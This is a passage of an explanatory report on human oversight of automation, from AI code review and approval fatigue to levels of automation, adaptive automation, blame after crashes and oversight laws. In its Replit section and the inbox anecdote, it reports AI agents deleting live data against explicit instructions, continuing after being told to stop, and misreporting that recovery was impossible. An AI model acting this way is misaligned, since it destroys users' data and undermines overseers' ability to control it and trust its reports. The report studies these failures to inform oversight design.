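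Reviewers did not necessarily treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Salerno and colleagues cite a study with nearly the opposite result, in which AI-co-authored pull requests merged faster and received fewer comments. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, despite saying they would treat it differently.

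The number of agents one person runs may affect human review more than whether AI helped write a particular change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference between them and other contributors.

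*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, links the growing review load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests, including low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers. Some companies have given up on human review. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

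These studies count reviews, comments and later corrections. To learn how many errors reviewers miss, researchers would have to plant known bugs in AI-written changes and see how many a reviewer finds when reading five changes a day and when reading 50. The medical trials in which doctors received flawed advice from ChatGPT took this approach.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reports that he had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may alter the software. The agent deleted his live database despite these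 instructions.

Lemkin was in charge in that he had set the agent's rules, including one to ["always show all proposed changes before implementing"]. The agent later acknowledged in its messages that it had disregarded this rule, according to SFist (2025). But Lemkin did not approve the deletion or see it happen. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered it on the ninth day of the project, and an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that he found the database erased when he returned to his work. His rule was a written instruction to the agent, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

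He could still have limited the damage afterwards, but he relied on the agent that had failed for information about the failure. It told him that recovery was impossible, and The Stack writes that he seemed to believe it, although Replit's documentation described how to restore a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data.

Most of this comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, which are good evidence of what he saw. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is not a reliable account of why it deleted the data, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without any record of what caused it.

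Yan recounts another case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox. She noticed and told it to stop, as a backup should, but it carried on. Lemkin never had the chance to give such an order. More attentive supervision would have made little difference in her case, and it would have helped in his only if he had been watching at the right moment and had a working control.

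### Which findings apply to agents

Alert fatigue has the most direct support of the earlier findings. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, a third of developers say they have become less careful, and reviewers approved more code without comment as their workload grew. The evidence is strongest for simple approvals, since people still often rejected plans.

It is reasonable to infer that people catch a smaller share of bad actions when those actions are rare. In Yan's study, where 39% of the actions were unwanted, people blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands that appeared once in a long session. But the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and prompt wording. Researchers could test the effect properly by giving everyone the same kind of prompts and changing only how many were dangerous.

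The rise in automatic approval could reflect either automation complacency or well-founded trust. The agents were improving while users gained experience, and none of these studies varied an agent's reliability as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their gauge-monitoring routine. Researchers could test for complacency by planting the same harmful action in the sessions of new and experienced users and comparing how often each group approves it.

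Research on vigilance and takeover times applies mostly by analogy to people who approve agents' actions. Answering a prompt every few seconds is very different from watching Mackworth's clock for rare signals, and a prompt that waits for an answer has no time limit. Time matters again when approval is automatic, because an agent can delete a database before its supervisor has finished reading the command.

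Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A reviewer who knows the system and sees three important requests a day may do far better than a hired tester answering the fiftieth prompt of the session, but the study did not include any such reviewers.

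## Dividing work between person and machine

Even with the same AI agent, a developer who approves its commands one at a time has a different job from one who reads the finished work. Researchers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to the person and which to the machine.

### Fitts's list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were advising on US air traffic control, compared what people and machines do well. This is a shortened version of their list.

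| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly to a signal |
| Recognising patterns | Applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Improvising | Repeating routine tasks |
| Recalling relevant facts after a long time | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Reasoning from particular cases | Calculating and reasoning from rules |
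| Exercising judgement | Doing many things at once |

Some entries are now out of date, since software can recognise patterns in mammograms. Neither column includes watching a reliable machine for rare errors, a job that many designers have since given to people.

The list also doesn't show how much better each side is. To allocate a task by comparing people with machines, a designer needs to know how well people would do it under the conditions of the new system. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a warning from 1985 that such data did not exist and "probably never will". They think the warning has proved right.

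### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of automation in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Later researchers usually present it in this form.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
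| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

These levels are unrelated to SAE's driving levels. A coding agent that asks before each command works at level 5. Jason Lemkin thought he had set his Replit agent to this level, but it was working at something closer to level 8 when it deleted his database.

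If the supervisor does nothing, the work waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Level 5 is therefore safer when the supervisor is absent, but it offers little protection when the supervisor approves every request without reading it.

The scale mostly describes decisions, but machines also gather information and carry out actions. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level. Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient an antibiotic that can build up to harmful levels if the kidneys are weak.

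| Stage | What software could do | An error the doctor or nurse would have to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Find the patient's weight, allergies and latest kidney test | The test dates from before the kidneys got worse |
| Information analysis | Estimate how fast the kidneys will clear the drug | The estimate uses a weight in pounds as if it were in kilograms |
| Decision and action selection | Recommend a dose | The dose is right for a different infection |
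| Action implementation | Send the order and run the infusion pump | The pump delivers the drug ten times too fast |

A hospital could automate the first two stages completely and leave the dose to the doctor, or let the doctor work out the dose and automate only the pump. If the software recommends a dose, a busy doctor has less reason to look at the kidney test, so automating the third stage can weaken the doctor's check on the first two.

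### The lumberjack effect

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out what happens as the degree of automation rises, either because the machine does more within a stage or because it takes on later stages. They used Kendall's tau, which for performance ranges from −1, meaning that people always did worse with more automation, to +1, meaning that they always did better.

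| Outcome | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over from failed automation | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work and made it feel easier, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without making recovery somewhat worse, so they doubted the common advice that a medium level is best.

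The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Like Endsley and Kiris, the researchers suggest that people who choose the actions themselves understand the situation better and so are better prepared to take over. They recommend keeping the person involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters.

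The figure of −0.90 is less solid than it looks. According to the paper's results table, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same Berlin team. The method also ranked two conditions equally unless they differed significantly, so it discarded effect sizes and could miss real effects in small studies.

Another experiment supports the same advice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a simulated flight. Pilots who kept the final decision to release weapons responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots whose automation did everything.

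Even where the lumberjack effect is real, more automation can be the better choice. Suppose each routine case goes better by an amount B, each failure costs an extra C, and the automation fails in a share q of cases. More automation is worthwhile on average when

(1 − q) × B > q × C

If an extra failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine improvement does good, the automation must fail in fewer than one case in 101 to do more good than harm. Designers therefore need to know this ratio, and laboratory studies of students may not show what it is for professionals.

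### Nuclear operators who did not fall harder

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. In those four experiments, the effect of more automation on routine performance was +1, 0, 0 and −0.82. Only one of the four measured the effect on recovery, which was zero.

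That zero is the value for Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, but the ranking method may have hidden an effect, because air traffic controllers in the experiment did worse when their aid missed a conflict than when they had no aid.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four nuclear control-room studies that used realistic simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for times when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

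In another study, they tried to measure how automated six realistic scenarios were by counting how often controllers, safety systems and operators acted, and for how long. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. Designers need to be able to tell which of two real situations is more automated before they can use a theory that depends on the degree of automation.

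The other two studies varied how much a computer helped operators follow written procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on failures, situation awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers who worked alone, so the second study used licensed crews. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction, and that handling of failures did not get worse.

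Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the failure was in the simulated plant, where a valve did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. One would expect a working aid to help operators deal with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the aid itself would have to stop or recommend a wrong step.

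They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and it perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference. Finally, the operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation rose.

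Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. The evidence from nuclear plants is also mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness.

The first objection is sound, because an experiment in which the aid never fails cannot show how well people recover from its failure.

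Jamieson and Skraaning are nonetheless right that nobody has shown the trade-off convincingly in professionals doing realistic work. In a better test, licensed crews would use procedure software that gives a wrong step at an unexpected moment, with enough crews at each degree of automation to detect a moderate difference. The answer matters for new plants. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as advanced reactors approach deployment.

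Experience outside the laboratory also bears on whether levels are a useful way to describe automation at all. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had begun with policies built on a strict ladder of automation levels. After using these policies, several dropped them and let pilots choose whatever combination of automated systems suited the situation. Pilots can switch the autopilot, guidance bars and autothrottle on and off separately, so the combinations do not form a ladder. On Asiana 214, for example, the autopilot was off while the pilots believed the autothrottle was still controlling speed.

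### Automating one part changes the rest

Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a more basic objection in 2002. Fitts's approach assumes that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. They argued that automation changes the remaining work and creates new work, so a comparison of human and machine strengths made beforehand no longer fits the job.

Once software recommends an antibiotic dose, somebody has to keep the patient's weight and allergy list up to date, because a wrong entry now leads directly to a wrong dose. The doctor has to answer alerts, and the pharmacist may have to check them. Staff need a plan for when the system is down. A doctor who used to phone the pharmacist about difficult cases may stop, and so lose conversations in which one of them might have noticed something else. *Impacts of machine learning on work* similarly points out that with automated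 diagnosis, somebody still has to notice the problem, collect the information, explain the result and carry out the fix.

Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together, instead of who does what. That is a good question, but someone still has to decide whether the software may send an order without the doctor's approval. Their objection is strongest as a warning about testing. A hospital that measures only the accuracy of the recommended doses will miss the errors that come from the new work the software creates.

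### Automation that changes with the situation

Designers have usually fixed the type and level of automation in advance, and *What to Automate* (2013) links many of automation's unexpected costs to this practice. Adaptive automation instead changes how much it does according to the situation or the person's state. It is meant to help people when they have too much to do and give them work when they have too little.

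The system needs some way to decide when to change. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reviews the main triggers, each of which has a weakness.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Take over navigation when a warning sounds | Responds in the same way whether or not the person is coping |
| Performance | Take over steering when the driver weaves | Needs a lot of data on normal performance, and may act only after things have gone wrong |
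| Physiological signals | Hand back a task when brain activity suggests disengagement | Measures alertness only indirectly and does not reveal what the person is thinking about |
| A model of the person | Hand back a task after 40 minutes, when a typical person will have stopped checking | May be wrong about this particular person |

Performance is an especially poor trigger for shifting work between a machine and its supervisor. Someone watching a machine does very little that a system can measure, so good and bad supervision look the same until something fails.

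Physiological signals do not depend on visible actions. Bailey and colleagues used electrical activity from the scalp to calculate an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta is the power of fast brain waves, which are associated with alertness, while alpha and theta are the power of slower waves associated with relaxation and drowsiness. The system averaged the signal over the previous 20 seconds and updated the index every two seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 667 metres in 20 seconds, so an index like this could track a gradual loss of engagement but not a glance at a phone.

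In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found moderate improvements in performance and safety and a larger reduction in workload. Triggers based on the person's state worked best, and those based on performance worked least well and least consistently. These results are only a rough guide, because the paper gives approximate effect sizes and many of the safety results are situation awareness scores or laboratory responses to failures. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term.

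### Brief returns to manual control

If people stop checking a machine that always does the task, the machine could occasionally give the task back to them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether frequently switching control between person and machine would cause problems. Their 24 participants did three simulated flight tasks at once, and for most participants the computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time.

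Automating one task helped people do some of the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. Their performance did not get significantly worse when they resumed manual control, but with only six people for each automated task, the experiment could have missed a moderate decline. People noticed only 50% of the small errors the computer made in tracking a target, 40% in monitoring gauges and 25% in managing fuel.

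Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a period of manual control improves monitoring afterwards. In three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel while watching an automated engine-monitoring task. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

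All participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. A scheduled return to manual control is the easiest kind to build because it needs no sensor or estimate of the operator's state. But the manual period may have worked as a reminder or a change of activity, and the effect, which lasted for part of a laboratory session, might disappear over months of use.

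David Kaber and Mica Endsley (2004) varied the level of automation and the share of the task during which it was on (20%, 40% or 60%). The level mainly determined how well people performed and understood the primary task. Low-level automation gave the best performance, and intermediate levels gave the best situation awareness. The share of time mainly affected workload and a second monitoring task, which people did better when the primary task was automated for longer. Better situation awareness did not bring better performance, so designers cannot assume that improving one will improve the other.

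### Letting the person decide

Automation is called adaptable when the person, rather than the machine, changes how work is divided between them. The machine then doesn't have to estimate the person's state, but the person has another decision to make.

In the first experiment by Bailey and colleagues, 40 students did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. For half of them, their own brain activity triggered the switches. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. This design separates the benefit of well-timed switches from the benefit of switching at all. Timing made no significant difference to performance, but people prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own brain activity triggered the switches.

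In the second experiment, people pressed a button to get ten seconds of automatic tracking. They managed fuel less well and reported more workload than people who received the same switches to automatic tracking without asking. The only significant difference between the button-pressing group and the brain-triggered group was that the button-pressing group reported more workload.

Johnson describes experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people who controlled the automation themselves were more confident and used more active strategies under high stress. Automation triggered by a person's performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious. Someone who makes a small mistake and immediately loses control of the task may feel that the machine is correcting them.

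A system can also propose a change and let the person accept it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators on a laboratory flight task. A model of the aviator's workload determined when automation should start. In some sessions the aviator chose whether to hand over the task, and in others the system imposed the change. Some displays explained the automation's state and reasons, and others did not.

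Voluntary handoffs helped aviators keep their understanding of the situation, a large effect (η² = 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), and rely on the automation more appropriately. The explanatory displays unexpectedly increased workload and lowered understanding. The best combination was a voluntary handoff with the simpler display. This result argues against always having automation explain itself, because reading an explanation takes attention from the task. Every session used adaptive automation, so the experiment does not show whether it is better than a fixed level.

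This result may differ from Bailey's because the aviators' choice took less work. Bailey's students had to decide when to ask for help and press the button again every ten seconds, while the aviators only had to answer a proposal. However, a system cannot rely on consent when the person is unable to give it, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Sharing the steering wheel

In a handoff, control passes from one side to the other, whereas in shared control the person and the machine act on the same controls together. In some Level 2 cars, the driver can move the car within its lane while the system keeps helping to steer. In others, the system stops steering as soon as the driver starts to steer.

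IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's do not. Owners watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. In one, a pickup towing a trailer drove close to the lane line, and in another it weaved in and out of its lane.

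| Situation | Owners whose cars share steering, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side |
| Passing the steady pickup | 26% more likely to steer to one side, 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |
| Passing the weaving pickup | 29% more likely to steer to one side, 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel |

Most owners thought their system allowed shared steering, even when it didn't, so the design may have influenced their habits without their knowing it. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers intervene less when they have to reactivate the system each time they do.

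These owners use the systems in their own cars, which makes the study more realistic than most research on function allocation. But it measured only what they said they would do. Ford buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers. Each group contained one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference alone probably does not explain the result. Shared steering also helps only a driver who sees the hazard. Ford's BlueCruise allows it, but neither driver steered before the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

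### The costs of adapting

Adaptive automation adds handoffs, and each one carries some risk. Suppose a car with fixed automation needs one emergency handoff in 50 hours, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. An adaptive car that hands control to the driver every ten minutes for practice makes 300 extra handoffs in that time. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, they add a risk of 0.3%, three times the risk of the emergency handoff they were meant to make safer. A practice handoff every two hours would add only 0.025%, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the emergency risk by more than a quarter.

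Automation that changes its own behaviour can also cause mode confusion, as it does in cockpits. A driver who has seen the car take over in difficult moments may wait for it to do so again when it won't.

The estimate of the person's state will sometimes be wrong. When the problem is rare, most interventions can be mistaken, as with hospital alerts. If people are overloaded 5% of the time, a system that detects 80% of these periods and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would be right in only about 30% of its interventions. A system can also miss a real problem, as Ford's camera did in Philadelphia when it failed to flag a driver who was probably looking at her phone.

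Even a correct estimate of an operator's engagement may not be enough to decide what the system should do. A bored operator and one who is falling asleep can both show low engagement. The bored operator may need more to do, but giving control to the one falling asleep could be fatal. A safe system would have to tell them apart, or bring the machine to a safe stop when it could not.

Some adaptive automation already in use avoids much of this difficulty by having the machine back up the person. Automatic emergency braking acts when a driver has not responded to an imminent collision. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The person stays in practice by doing the work, while the machine monitors for danger without fatigue. But the machine has to recognise the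 danger in time, which Ford's sensors did not do in Philadelphia.

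## Who is responsible when the human backup fails

When a person and a machine share a task, the blame for a failure rarely matches how the work was divided. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, but not Uber, although the company had removed other safeguards that might have prevented the death.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that less of the force reaches the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator for an automated system's failure can similarly protect the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over the system.

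One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But when the accident began, workers were trying to fix a clogged pipe. The plant's managers had known about the clog for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

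Elish also blames the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone, because the autopilot has not malfunctioned. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised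 accident, before anyone has examined the design.

Her evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often operators take more blame than they deserve. She wrote about public perceptions, not legal liability. She accepts that society has to hold people accountable because it can't do the same with a machine. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's.

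### When blaming the supervisor is fair

Blame can only be misplaced if there is some standard for placing it correctly. A reasonable one is that supervisors are to blame for a failure if they met four conditions:

- Knowledge: they knew that something was wrong, or would have known if they had done their job.
- Ability: they had the skill and the controls to respond.
- Time: they could have responded before the harm became unavoidable.
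- Authority: they were allowed to overrule or stop the machine.

The Therac-25 technicians did not meet the knowledge condition, because only the patients' reports of pain suggested a fault. The Three Mile Island operators knew something was wrong, but Elish argues that they lacked the information and authority to correct it. The crew of Air France 447 had the authority and, briefly, enough information, but they had little practice in the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

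Vasquez is a harder case. She could brake at any moment and knew she was supposed to watch the road. She had only about a second to react after she looked up, but that was because she had looked away. People can be to blame for an earlier choice that left them unable to act later, as drunk drivers are. This reasoning applies much better to a supervisor who picks up a phone than to one whose mind wanders after 40 uneventful minutes, because people don't choose when their attention lapses.

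Uber's managers met all four conditions more clearly than Vasquez did. They knew that operators were using phones, could have restored the second operator, had months to do it, and needed nobody's permission. This doesn't excuse Vasquez, since Uber's blame doesn't have to reduce hers.

### The Tempe prosecution

Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison.

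In July 2023 the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

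The outcome closely fits Elish's pattern, but part of it has a less troubling explanation. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. They had a video of Vasquez looking down, whereas Uber's failures were spread across decisions by many people, none of whom was in the car. Declining to charge a company is therefore different from finding it blameless. But because of the plea, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's.

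### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury weighed responsibility for a Tesla crash near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving home with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. He ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

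In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that jurors set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

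McGee met the four conditions about as clearly as a driver can. He was driving at 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and had repeatedly set off Autopilot's inattention warnings, according to Marquette University Law School. But he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Judge Beth Bloom cited that testimony when she ruled before the trial that his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). If Tesla encouraged a false belief about what the car would do, it weakened the supervisor's knowledge, which is a reason to give Tesla some of the blame.

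The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have restricted where Autopilot would run, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) added that braking for objects beside the road would have caused false alarms, and that manufacturers will drop safety features if including one makes them liable for leaving out others.

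Tesla's argument is stronger on braking than on the other two features, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways. Both features were rare in 2019 but clearly possible. It is hard to know whether they would have changed what McGee did. Drivers reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too, and he was already overriding part of the system. But if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he would have had to steer for himself and might have been less willing to bend down.

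The verdict may do little for supervisors themselves. Marquette University Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing for their own injuries, even if a jury found the same design defect.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170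 million. In September, the victims' side defended the verdict, arguing that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict.

### Laws that require a human overseer

Courts assign responsibility after an accident, but some laws require human oversight in advance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

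- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, and an ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk.

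The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not help much, since the students Linda Skitka tested still followed many wrong instructions after training on it. Article 14 of the Act also requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for some police and border work. Skitka found no benefit from having people work together in pairs, but two people who check separately may do better if neither knows the other's answer.

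These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each decision without thinking about it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

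Washington State allows government agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The definition does not mention time, so a trained official with that authority could satisfy it while spending 30 seconds on each case.

### Ben Green's objection

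Ben Green (not the Marc Green who disputed the NTSB's findings on Tempe) thinks such laws can make things worse. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, official guidance, and documents on two controversial risk assessment tools. He argues that the policies share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human who has the final say, and leave that person to answer for the harm.

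Laboratory evidence on complacency and automation bias supports Green's first claim well, although unreliable oversight can still be useful. People in Yan's experiment blocked most of an AI assistant's unnecessary actions when they had to approve each one. But an agency that assumes such a check catches everything will accept algorithms it should reject. The claim about legitimacy is harder to prove because it depends on what governments would have done without the oversight rules. Some might have rejected the algorithm, while others might have used it with nobody checking.

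Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed public review. Adding a human overseer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

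An agency could collect some of this evidence before launch. A benefits office might give its staff 200 past cases, with errors planted in 10 of the algorithm's recommendations, and count how many they correct at their normal pace. The pace matters because reviewers can be rushed. Green said that the people overseeing Google's decisions to ban email accounts "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). An agency that wants its algorithm approved has an incentive to make the test easy, so somebody else should choose the cases. The test should also include staff working without the algorithm, since their decisions may be worse than the algorithm-assisted ones Green worries about.

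### The case for the rules

Requiring a human overseer can be worthwhile even if that person misses many errors, because it gives people affected by a decision somebody who can explain it and change it. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected still has a right to human intervention and to contest the result. Green himself accepts that many government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which a fixed rule may not anticipate.

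Appeals also avoid much of the difficulty of watching for rare errors. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checking all of them would find one error in every 50 cases. But if appeals come from 30% of the people wrongly refused and 3% of everyone else, the reviewer sees about 35 cases, six of them errors. That is roughly one in six, and each case comes with an argument for why the decision might be wrong. However, the other 14 errors stand, because those people did not know they had been wronged or could not face the paperwork. Appeals therefore need to be easy, and agencies also need to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

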